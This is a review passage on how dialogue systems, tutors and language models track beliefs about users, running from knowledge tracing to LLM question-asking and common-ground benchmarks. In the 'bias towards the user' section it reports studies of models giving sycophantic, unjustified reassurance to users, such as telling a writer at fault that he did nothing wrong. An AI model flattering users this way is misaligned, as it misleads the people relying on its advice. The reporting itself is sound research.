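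Young and colleagues report a test with 5,000 simulated conversations at each of several noise levels. With little noise, a conventional system that used only the most likely input did as well as one that tracked beliefs. With more noise, belief tracking was clearly better even with a hand-written strategy, and better still with a trained one. In a live test in 2010 on a bus information line in Pittsburgh, two POMDP systems handled high error rates better than a hand-built system that its developers had refined for years. The hand-built system was slightly better when recognition was good. The simulation is better evidence for the belief state itself because the live systems differed in many other ways, but it didn't involve real callers.

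Training a strategy also requires knowing whether a conversation went well, but Young and colleagues write that many callers will say it did just to be polite. A "yes" at the end of a call is therefore unreliable evidence for the designers, as "uh-huh" in the middle is for Ana.

For the few minutes of a call, these systems mostly track what the caller wants. One troubleshooting system came closer to Ana's job because it treated the state of a modem as evidence alongside the caller's words, and could run test signals as well as speak.

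### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs track what a student knows over weeks. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor that estimates the probability that a student has learned each programming rule it teaches. It treats a rule as either learned or not, and updates the probability every time the student has a chance to use the rule. The method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, needs four numbers, and the values here are invented.

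| Number | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Probability that the student knows the rule before first using it | 0.40 |
| Slip | Probability of a wrong answer from someone who knows it | 0.10 |
| Guess | Probability of a right answer from someone who doesn't | 0.20 |
| Learning | Probability that someone who doesn't know it learns it at each opportunity | 0.15 |

Suppose the rule is that the bridge has to restart before the router, and Ben gets the order right:

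P(knows | right) = 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

He may also have learned the rule by using it, so the estimate for next time is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.79. On the next call he gets the order wrong:

P(knows | wrong) = 0.79 × 0.10 / (0.79 × 0.10 + 0.21 × 0.80) = 0.32

After another learning step, the estimate is 0.42. This is the same filter, except that it corrects first and predicts afterwards. The learning step raises the estimate even after a mistake, because a mistake is also a chance to learn.

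Corbett and Anderson's model has no forgetting. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the version that does:

P(knows next time) = P(knows | answer) × (1 − forgetting) + P(doesn't know | answer) × learning

| | No forgetting | Forgetting of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Change before the next call | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 |
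| Change before the next call | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Corbett and Anderson's tutor set extra exercises until the estimated probability that the student knew each rule in a section reached 0.95. With the numbers above and no forgetting, the estimate for a rule would reach 0.95 after two right answers in a row.

Corbett and Anderson tested the method on 25 students learning the programming language Lisp. Predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.71 across 203 exercise steps. But students who needed more exercises to reach 0.95 did worse on the final quiz (a correlation of −0.44), even though everyone had to reach the same level and should therefore have done equally well. They suggest that this may partly reflect study habits, or the change from the tutor to a different programming environment for the quiz. Another possible reason is that the tutor used the same four numbers for every student.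 When Corbett and Anderson split the class by quiz score, the best-fitting prior was about 30% higher for the stronger students than for the weaker ones, and the learning rate was about 10% higher. A single set of numbers therefore probably overestimated what struggling students knew.

### Can the answers fix the numbers?

Corbett and Anderson estimated their four parameters from earlier students' answers, which is better than having designers guess them. But answers may not be enough to determine the values. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that the model's average learning curve depends on only three parameters, so the curve alone can't determine all four.

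For example, replacing the prior of 0.40 and guess of 0.20 with 0.30 for each doesn't change the predicted share of students who get each question right, which is 48% on the first question and 54% on the second. But after one right answer, the estimated probability that a student knows the skill is 0.75 with the original numbers and only 0.56 with the new ones. Telling the two sets apart requires individual students' records, because 36% of students should get both of the first two questions right with the original numbers, compared with 32% with the new ones.

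Pradhan and colleagues' software limits guess and slip to at most 0.5, which rules out the strangest solutions, and estimates a distribution for each number instead of a single value. They tested it on about 2,400 simulated answers from 100 students. Most estimates were close to the true values, but the estimated forgetting rate was 0.022 when the true rate was 0.01. Ben will never give Ana that many answers about restarting boxes, so a tracer for him would have to estimate most of its numbers from other people's answers. A hierarchical version of the software does this by starting each student or group near the average and moving away as evidence comes in, much as CHAI does with word meanings.

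### What a distribution adds over a year

A distribution has three advantages over a simple note such as "Ben knows the bridge" or a score for how well he knows it.

Suppose Ana wants to know what share of her instructions Ben can follow without help. A common way to represent a belief about a share is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a / (a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b, so the distribution separates having little evidence from having balanced evidence.

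| Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

If Ana initially treated every share as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), she would reach Beta(2, 2) after one success and one failure, and Beta(20, 20) after 19 of each. The score would be 0.50 in both cases, but one more call can teach her much more in the first.

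Basic knowledge tracing doesn't record how much evidence its estimate is based on. Its hidden state has only two values, so the belief about a rule is a single number, and an estimate of 0.42 changes in the same way after the next answer whether it is based on two answers or fifty. Recording the amount of evidence requires a finer hidden state, such as a share between 0 and 1, or a distribution over the model's four parameters.

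A distribution can also allow for changes in what Ben knows. If he takes a course in networking, a long record can make Ana's estimate too slow to adjust. Starting from Beta(20, 20), the mean would be only 0.67 even after 20 successes in a row. To allow for change, Ana could multiply both counts by 0.9 every week. After ten weeks, Beta(20, 20) would become about Beta(7, 7). The mean would stay the same, since Ben may have either learned or forgotten things, but it would shift more with each new observation.

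If she expects Ben to forget, the estimate itself should fall over time. If she starts out 0.95 sure that he knows the restart order, and he has a 5% chance of forgetting it each week, her estimate should be 0.57 after ten weeks without a call. She needs at least 0.75 to go on without asking, so she should ask. If the chance were 1% a week, her estimate would be 0.86 and she could go on. Her decision depends on a forgetting rate that nobody has measured for Ben. A tracer that updates only when he answers a question would still be at 0.95.

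Finally, new evidence can correct a distribution without any special procedure, whereas a stored note stays as it is until somebody decides to delete it. With the numbers in the example, one wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.70, and a second, after a learning step, lowers it to 0.27. In Young and colleagues' systems, an objection from the user lowers the probability of the current best guess, and another guess replaces it.

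### When the model leaves out the truth

Bayes' rule can only move probability between states the model contains. Corbett and Anderson suspected that some of their students had learned rules that the tutor didn't list. The early exercises used simple lists, so students could get the answers right with their everyday idea of a list, without understanding that lists in Lisp can contain other lists. The tutor would still credit them with the intended rule. Stronger and weaker students had similar learning estimates on these exercises, but the stronger students generally had higher estimates when the same operations came up with more complex material.

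Ben could mislead Ana in the same way. Suppose he always restarts the box with the green light, and for months only the bridge has a green light. Every success raises her estimate that he knows which box is the bridge. Then the router's light turns green and he restarts the router. If her model had only two states, "knows" and "doesn't know", she would have to treat this as a slip or as forgetting, and both would be wrong. If she had given even a small probability to "goes by the light", that one mistake would have raised it sharply. She can't list every wrong idea he might have, though, so a cautious model needs a leftover state for ideas nobody thought of, with likelihoods that somebody has to invent.

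A tracer also estimates only what Ben knows, not what he and Ana share. If Ana saw in the router's log that he had restarted the boxes in the right order, her estimate would go up, but the order would not become common ground. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, describe "false agreements", in which people who see a situation differently wrongly believe they have coordinated. To detect these, the state needs a second variable for what Ben believes is shared, with its own transition model. If Ana told him "you've got the order right now", that variable would change, though he would learn nothing about the boxes.

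### Neural rivals

Bayesian tracing treats each skill separately, so what Ben learns about the bridge doesn't change the model's estimate of what he knows about the router. Deep Knowledge Tracing, introduced in 2015, instead gives a neural network the student's whole sequence of answers and has it predict the next one. Later models use attention, which lets a network pick out the earlier answers that matter most. According to *DIKT* (2026), these neural methods have substantially improved predictions.

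The advantage may not last. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, trained models on one school year of data from an online learning platform and tested them on that year and later ones, from 2019 to 2024. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the straight line that best fits each model's scores.

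| Model | AUC in the year of training | Change per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, tracking individual exercises | 0.921 | −0.049 |
| Attention, tracking skills | 0.879 | −0.028 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, with forgetting | 0.842 | −0.010 |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 0.743 | −0.020 |
| Performance Factors Analysis, which counts past successes and failures | 0.729 | −0.015 |

On these lines, both attention models fall behind Bayesian tracing after about two years. Lee and colleagues suggest that attention models pick up long-range patterns that change from year to year, such as the order in which schools teach skills. Size alone doesn't explain the decline, since Deep Knowledge Tracing had more parameters than the skill-based attention model and declined less.

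The results may not carry over to other data. Bayesian tracing beat Deep Knowledge Tracing from the start, which doesn't fit the usual account of neural progress well. Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues included forgetting, which Pradhan and colleagues say narrows the gap on several datasets. The comparison also used only basic versions of each model. The data show changes in populations of students, whereas Ana is concerned with a change in one person.

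Neural models also need a lot of data. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026) warn in *RegKT* that Deep Knowledge Tracing tends to overfit small datasets, learning their quirks along with their patterns. General-purpose language models don't seem to be a ready substitute, since *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) reports that specialised tracing models outperform them.

*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compares six Bayesian and neural models and points out that models with similar predictive quality can disagree about when a student should move on. They disagree partly because they estimate different things. Bayesian tracing estimates the probability that Ben knows the restart order, while Deep Knowledge Tracing predicts the probability that he will get it right next time. If his probability of knowing it is 0.79, his probability of getting it right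 is 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20, or 0.75. If he slips one time in ten, an accurate prediction can never be above 0.90, so a tutor that waited for it to reach 0.95 would never let him move on.

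## Language models and beliefs about the user

Suppose Ben types his questions to a language model instead of phoning Ana. The model predicts the next word from the text in its prompt, which normally includes the conversation so far. It has no variable for whether Ben knows which box is the bridge, so nothing in it corresponds to Ana's 0.67. Its replies may still suit him, because the conversation contains the evidence that she would have used. Some researchers have added a separate belief state and used the model to supply hypotheses and probabilities. Others have tested how well a model does with the conversation alone.

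### Finding the question that reveals most

A language model can list what each person in a conversation might privately know, which Estienne and colleagues had no systematic way to do. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that has a model list what a user may have in mind, then asks questions to find out which entry is right. The program treats each question as an experiment, and its name refers to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative experiment.

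One of their tests is the game 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify something by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. On each turn:

1. The language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the conversation, such as names of famous people.
2. The program checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If the model gives one of those answers too low a probability under the hypothesis, the program drops the hypothesis.
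3. All the surviving hypotheses, including those left from the previous turn, get equal probability.
4. The model proposes several questions, and the program estimates how much each would reveal.
5. The program asks the best one and adds the answer to the record.

The program scores questions by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would lower the entropy of the hypotheses:

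EIG(x) = H[p(y)] − Σ p(θ) × H[p(y | θ)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer, θ is a hypothesis and H is entropy. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is now. The second measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if the program knew what the user had in mind. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a man born in the 20th century.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the program knew who he was | Information gain |
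|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the metal question is hard to predict, but it would be nearly as hard to predict for a known person, so it reveals almost nothing about the user. Earlier programs generally left out the second term, which measures how uncertain the answer would be if the person were known, and might have wasted a turn on this question.

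When Ana's estimate is 0.5, saying "okay?" has an expected information gain of only 0.12 bits, using the likelihoods for "uh-huh". Asking Ben which box he is going to restart has an expected gain of 1 bit if his answer always shows whether he knows. Information gain doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be, so Dong and colleagues used the value of information instead.

### Why the conversation was not enough

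Choudhury and colleagues tested the program with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Each played 100 games about animals, 100 about celebrities and 100 about things, with a separate copy of the model giving the answers. The table averages the results over the six models.

| How the questioner works | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks questions | 36% | 28% | 27% |
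| Full calculation, but with unchecked hypotheses from the model | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| The model picks the best of the proposed questions by its own judgement | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| The program picks the question with the least predictable answer | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

The second row shows the result of leaving the history in the prompt. This version kept the information-gain calculation and the likelihoods, but took its hypotheses straight from the model without checking them against earlier answers. Across all games, it did slightly worse than a model that calculated nothing (27% against 30%).

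Two faults explain much of this. First, the models' hypotheses often contradicted the conversation. After learning that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its 15 candidates. Second, the models settled on a few candidates too early. In one case, 200 separate draws produced mostly the same handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Both faults got worse as the conversation grew longer.

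Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the answers in such a conversation are hard to combine because each is about something different. They also cite evidence that examples in a prompt mostly help a model recognise a task it saw in training. What one user has in mind is not in the training data, so the model can learn it only from the user's answers.

The idea of "the model's belief" is also problematic, because a language model generally gives different joint probabilities for a hypothesis and an answer depending on which is drawn first. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference. Choudhury and colleagues draw the hypothesis first, because a model's probabilities over a few answer options are more meaningful than its probabilities over every possible name or description. A version that drew the answer first found the target in 42% of games on average, compared with 71% for BED-LLM.

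BED-LLM gives all surviving hypotheses equal probability, so its belief state is closer to Stalnaker's set of worlds than to a full distribution. An answer that makes a hypothesis somewhat less likely either removes it or leaves it as probable as the other survivors.

The method also helped less in a second test, where the answers were less clear-cut than in 20 Questions. The program could ask five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste before recommending ten films. The users were 200 written profiles played by a language model, which also rated the recommendations. BED-LLM's films got higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, and the lead was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

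### Answers that only partly settle the matter

Suppose a program thinks Ben means either the flat box or the square one, and asks whether the box he means has a green light. He means the flat one, but its green light looks yellowish to him, so he says no. A program that removes every hypothesis that conflicts with an answer would never consider the flat box again.

Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, avoid this by smoothing the likelihoods:

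P′(answer | hypothesis) = 0.7 × P(answer | hypothesis) + 0.3

An answer that was impossible under a hypothesis now has a likelihood of 0.3, and one that was certain still has a likelihood of 1. The likelihoods for yes and no then add up to 1.3, but this does not affect how the program compares hypotheses. If the two boxes were equally likely, Ben's "no" lowers the probability of the flat one to 0.23 instead of zero. If he then says yes to "is it by the window?", which is true only of the flat box, its probability returns to 0.5.

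The program starts with a fixed list of hypotheses and has the model state each likelihood as a number, which it stores for reuse. Unlike BED-LLM, it looks two questions ahead, and it stops when one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8. Because it assumes that answers are independent given the hypothesis, it would count Ben's answer twice if it asked him the same thing in different words. Ana would make the same mistake if she treated a second polite "uh-huh" as new evidence.

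Arnould and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat as both questioner and answerer in 20 Questions, with 111 targets, and in Detective Cases, where the program questions five suspects to find a murderer. They compared CA-BED with the model simply asking questions, and with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that also plans ahead but removes hypotheses outright.

| Method | Detective Cases | 20 Questions |
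|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks questions | 27.6% | 57.7% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 60.4% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with smoothing | 33.0% | 90.1% |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0% | 89.2% |

Smoothing accounts for the whole gain in 20 Questions. The older method with smoothing scored higher than CA-BED there, although the difference may be due to chance. CA-BED's more finely graded likelihoods seem to help only in the murder cases, where the evidence is more ambiguous. Even in those cases, CA-BED was wrong more than half the time, while guessing would have been right one time in five.

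Another check makes the gains harder to interpret. Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model and had it name the answer. It was right about 95% of the time in both tasks when the original model had simply asked questions. With CA-BED's conversations, it was right 43% of the time in the murder cases and 86% in 20 Questions. Arnould and colleagues suggest that plain questioning often includes direct guesses, and that a confirmed guess reveals the answer to anyone reading the conversation. But the plain-questioning conversations may also have contained enough evidence that the questioner didn't use. In that case, the belief state would mainly help the model draw conclusions from the answers, rather than ask better questions.

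### Tracking needs and readiness

What a user wants from a conversation is vaguer than the hidden answer in 20 Questions, and it can change. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built UKA, a system that comforts distressed people. It keeps up to three descriptions of what the user may need, such as praise or a balanced analysis of the problem. After each reply, it computes how well the language model predicts the user's words when playing a person with each need, then turns these scores into probabilities.

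UKA averages the log-probabilities of the words in the reply, whereas Bayes' rule would add them up. Suppose a reply of 20 words has an average log-probability of −2.0 if the user wants praise and −2.2 if he wants analysis. UKA gives praise a probability of 0.55, while Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, would give 0.98. The lower figure may be the better estimate, since much of a person's wording has nothing to do with what he needs, but it is not a posterior in the ordinary sense.

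UKA's formula also has no term for the previous belief, so it is not the predict-and-correct filter. Earlier evidence affects the estimate only through the conversation in the prompt, an approach that failed in Choudhury and colleagues' test.

UKA chooses a reply by simulating how the user would react to each candidate under each possible need. It favours candidates whose simulated reactions differ from need to need, because the user's real reaction will then show which need is correct. It also favours replies that resemble strategies it stored during earlier practice conversations.

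Xu and colleagues tested UKA with Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Seed-1.6-36B and Qwen3-235B on three emotional support benchmarks, with language models simulating the users. On one benchmark, Qwen3-235B scored 63.4 points with a plain prompt and 82.9 with UKA. The score fell to 79.2 without the tracking of needs and to 70.5 without the stored strategies, so most of the gain came from the strategies. To check UKA's beliefs about users, the researchers showed annotators each simulated user's real setting and asked which of two inferred needs fitted it better. The annotators chose the need UKA ranked higher between 65.3% and 85.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

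Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, track how ready a person is to change a habit. Their system, PUMA, distinguishes three stages: not considering a change, considering one, and preparing for one. Its theory comes from neuroscience and uses the term "free energy", but its belief update has the same solution as the filter. The system should choose the distribution that stays closest to what it predicted while best explaining what the user just said, then choose the action expected to leave the least uncertainty about the user and bring about the preferred outcome.

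In practice, fixed modules that run on a language model carry out these steps, so the probabilities are the language model's own estimates. On 427 turns from annotated counselling sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time, and a language model with a long prompt did so 66.7% of the time, a difference of about nine turns. PUMA's advantage was larger for predicting the next stage on another dataset, where it was right 53.2% of the time, against 43.0% for the better of two long-prompt baselines.

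PUMA also moved more simulated clients to the preparing stage than the best rival did, 75.9% against 52% with Qwen3-8B and 83% against 59% with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the step that chooses actions lowered the Qwen3-8B figure from 75.9% to 62.1%, a difference of four clients if the test had 29 clients, which would fit these percentages. A language model acting as judge rated PUMA's replies higher than those of the human counsellors (4.37 against 3.85 out of 5), which is a reason to be cautious about the judge.

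The four systems get their likelihoods in different ways.

| System | What it estimates | Source of the likelihoods | Evidence that they are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | What the user has in mind | The model's probabilities for each answer option | Only indirect: the questions find the target more often |
| CA-BED | Which item on a fixed list is right | Numbers the model writes out, then smoothed | Only indirect: the success rates |
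| UKA | What the user needs | How well the model predicts the user's latest reply under each need | Agrees with people's choice 65–86% of the time |
| PUMA | How ready the user is to change | Prompted estimates | Right stage in 69% of turns |

None of these studies checked whether events with a stated probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. All of them used simulated users in their main tests, and a language model playing the user may answer much as another language model expects. It might be harder to tell what Ben understands, since he says "uh-huh" when he is lost.

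### What models infer without a belief state

Researchers can test the beliefs a model forms from the conversation alone by comparing its probabilities after each piece of evidence with those given by Bayes' rule. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did this in *BayesBench* with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

In the simplest task, a model received the results of 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted each next flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the rule that Ana used for "the pancake" gives the correct probability of heads, which is 0.73 after 15 heads in 20 flips. All the models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Ana would make the same mistake as the larger models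 if one "uh-huh" moved her estimate from 0.5 to 0.95.

Another task resembles tracking one user. Each model read descriptions of four types of film viewer, then saw one viewer's ratings of 50 films with the titles hidden. It had to estimate the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from those given by Bayes' rule, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

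| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for his next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at inferring the viewer's type, but their predictions of what he would do were further from the correct ones. Some error was unavoidable because the models saw only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. But this was true of every model, so it can't explain why the larger ones did worse. Naming the most likely type in the prompt improved some models' predictions, which suggests that they had not fully used what they had inferred.

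In the third kind of task, the model must also account for the user's manner of speaking. A patient who reports the "worst pain ever" may be in danger or may be exaggerating, so the model has to infer both the illness and the patient's style. Rubio-Fernandez and Jara-Ettinger's listeners had a similar problem with speakers who might always add colour words. Samanta and colleagues tested models on 100 medical cases, each told by a simulated patient who was accurate, anxious, dismissive or attached to a self-diagnosis. By mid-conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the correct style. Their judgements of urgency were much less reliable. Even with accurate patients, the models mistook between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases for emergencies.

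### A bias towards the user

Samanta and colleagues also compared what happens when a model reads evidence and when it discusses that evidence. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. In one condition, the model received the facts in order. In the other, a simulated writer told the same story in conversation and the model replied as an adviser.

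The models gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault when they were talking to him. This bias was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous. It shrank in larger models as more evidence arrived but tended to persist in smaller ones. By the end, talking to the writer had made the models less accurate when he was at fault and more accurate when he wasn't, so average accuracy changed clearly only for Qwen 14B and 32B.

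The writer's style hardly affected the models' final verdicts, but it did affect their replies. Models reassured writers who blamed themselves and sympathised with those who defended themselves. Llama 3B told one apologetic writer that he had done nothing wrong, although the evidence showed that he had. A language model judge found that the evidence so far did not justify much of this support. The rate of unjustified support was highest, at 72%, for writers who defended themselves.

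This matters for grounding because the user also treats the model's reply as evidence of what they share. If Ben says he has restarted the bridge and the model congratulates him, he will reasonably assume they both believe he picked the right box. The congratulation also stays in the prompt, where it may affect the model's later replies.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Developers could train the model to update as Bayes' rule requires instead of adding a belief state. Samanta and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the behaviour of a Bayesian assistant, and that this improved the models' recommendations over several rounds with a user. This approach needs no separate calculation or list of hypotheses during the conversation.

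Samanta and colleagues object that the evaluation mainly measured agreement with the assistant's choices, not with its probabilities. In a decision like Ana's, a model that is 0.80 sure that Ben knows the box and one that is 0.99 sure will both go on when the threshold is 0.75. If a mistake would waste an hour and the threshold is 0.98, only the second, overconfident model will go on. A model that has learned the right choices at one level of risk may therefore make the wrong ones at another.

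### Who asks and who repairs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted the actions people and models take to establish understanding in real conversations. They compared conversations between people and OpenAI models, from WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels.

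| | Users with language models | Users with human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User's turns that reword an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant's turns that give much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| How many times as often users follow up as assistants do | 15.6 | 1.7 |

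Shaikh and colleagues summarise the first two rows by saying that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the models' users. Human assistants clarified as rarely as the models did. That 2% rate may have been enough for the human assistants, whose users mostly had well-defined requests such as booking a hotel, but too low for chatbots, whose users ask for help with anything. The correction rates support this reading, since users of language models had to make corrections six times as often as users of human assistants.

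Failures of understanding also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns dealt with such a failure, but the rate was 30% for turns right after one that did. An early failure may cause later ones, but some requests are also harder to get across.

Shaikh and colleagues used these findings to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the request alone whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or follow up. They then scored other models on whether they asked a clarifying or follow-up question when, and only when, the prediction called for one.

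Seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Opus 3, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters) averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question but on only 2% of the rest. These rates imply that a program that never asked a question would score about 22%, so the models did little better than that.

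RIFTS relies on weak predictions. The predictor scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, although Shaikh and colleagues kept only its correct and most confident predictions. The examples are also debatable. RIFTS treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that calls for clarification, but many people would want a list of causes before any questions. When Shaikh and colleagues used a predictor of the same kind to tell Llama 3.1 8B when to ask, its score rose to 54%. A prompt can therefore change the behaviour, but the gain was probably larger because the same method had chosen the requests. RIFTS also does not penalize needless questions, so it cannot test whether asking was worthwhile.

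### Working on a task together

In many tasks, success depends on two people understanding each other, and that success is harder to fake than an "I see". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. A helper sees a pattern of four blocks, and a worker must reproduce it by choosing from 24 similar pieces. The model played the helper with half the people and the worker with the other half. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

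Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the worker's progress. They did not improve over the four puzzles, although the same pieces came up each time, whereas directors in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment needed far fewer words by the sixth round. Human pairs use more words to make up for lacking a shared view, but these pairs did not use significantly more.

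The comparison is loose because Poelitz and colleagues did not test pairs of people on their version of the puzzle. With 20 people in each condition, four puzzles may also be too few to detect improvement.

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave each participant different knowledge. Three directors each saw one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and a builder who saw none of it had to follow their instructions. All four were language models. The builder was GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, and the directors were these models or Qwen3.5-9B.

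Their theory defines when the others can act on a message. The message has to be true of what the speaker sees and add something that the board does not already show. The listener also has to be able to recover its content, which they measure as

(facts in the message that the speaker can see) / (facts in the message, plus facts the speaker can see that are still missing from the board)

with each fact in the bottom line counted once. Suppose a director can see three facts that are missing from the board and states one of them clearly. The score is 1/3. If the wording also allows a false reading, it drops to 1/4. They predict that false or irrelevant messages will lead to failed moves, while vague or incomplete ones will lead to legal moves that put a block in the wrong place.

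A message gets the full score of 1 only if it contains everything the director could contribute, but people often share information bit by bit. Khani and colleagues' players did this, and Thompson's helpers did it more when turns were quick. A clear message about one block can be what the builder needs next.

VanderHoeven and colleagues first measured how well the models did when everyone could see everything.

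| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder alone, with all the views | 92.2% of the structure complete | 93.4% |
| Three directors and a builder, all with all the views | 39.9% | 45.9% |

Having to communicate seems to have kept the models from building half of the structure, even though no one had private knowledge. But the lone builder also received a list of correct moves at every step, so communication may not account for the whole difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues report that when knowledge was unequal, the models showed some ability to work out what speakers meant but still struggled. Prompting them to reason about the directors' messages and letting the builder try out moves first could improve the results. Different shortcomings in the messages predicted different kinds of failure.

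### Newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models they tested are mostly small, such as GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and the RIFTS and BED-LLM results come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

Simple inference errors are the most likely to have become less common. Stronger models should seldom propose Rosa Parks after learning that the person is male, and in BayesBench the larger models were better at working out a user's type or style. A separate belief state may therefore help less than it used to, but it still helped small recent models. In Arnould and colleagues' 20 Questions, GPT-5.4-nano found the answer 29% of the time by simply asking questions and 82% of the time with CA-BED.

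The larger models in BayesBench overreacted more, so overconfidence is less likely to disappear with size alone. Samanta and colleagues cite evidence that further training after a model has learned to predict text tends to make its probabilities less accurate. A newer model's overconfidence would then depend on how its developers trained it.

How often a model asks questions also depends on its training and instructions, which developers can change quickly. Poelitz and colleagues note that Microsoft's Copilot Researcher already responds to a first request with clarifying questions. The 2% figure in RIFTS comes from particular models without such instructions, so it would be a poor guide to how a current assistant behaves.

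### Facts about a user and agreements with a user

If Ben comes back after a month, the old conversation may no longer be in the prompt, in which case the assistant has to rely on whatever it stored. PUMA keeps a long-term memory of a user's preferences, history, goals and habits. UKA stores strategies that worked in a certain kind of situation, for use with any user. Neither keeps a separate record of what the system and the user have agreed.

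An assistant's note that Ben calls the bridge "the pancake" could have several origins. He and the assistant may have agreed on the name, he may have used it once without the assistant commenting on it, or the assistant may have read it in an email to his sister. The fact about Ben is the same in each case, but if the assistant writes "restart the pancake", he will find this normal in the first case, may be puzzled in the second and may be alarmed in the third.

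The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ben and the assistant agreed that it would always check that he had a copy of a box's settings before telling him to wipe them. If the assistant's memory contains only "Ben has a flat bridge and a white router", it no longer includes the agreement. Ben still remembers it, so if the assistant tells him to wipe a box without warning him, he will assume he has a copy.

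In Clark and Schaefer's terms, a record of an agreement would need both phases of the contribution: what one person proposed and what the other did to accept it. A probabilistic version would also need separate estimates of whether Ben uses the name and whether he expects the assistant to know it. The assistant might be 0.95 sure of the first and only 0.3 sure of the second. The two can change independently, since Ben may forget the agreement but keep using the name.

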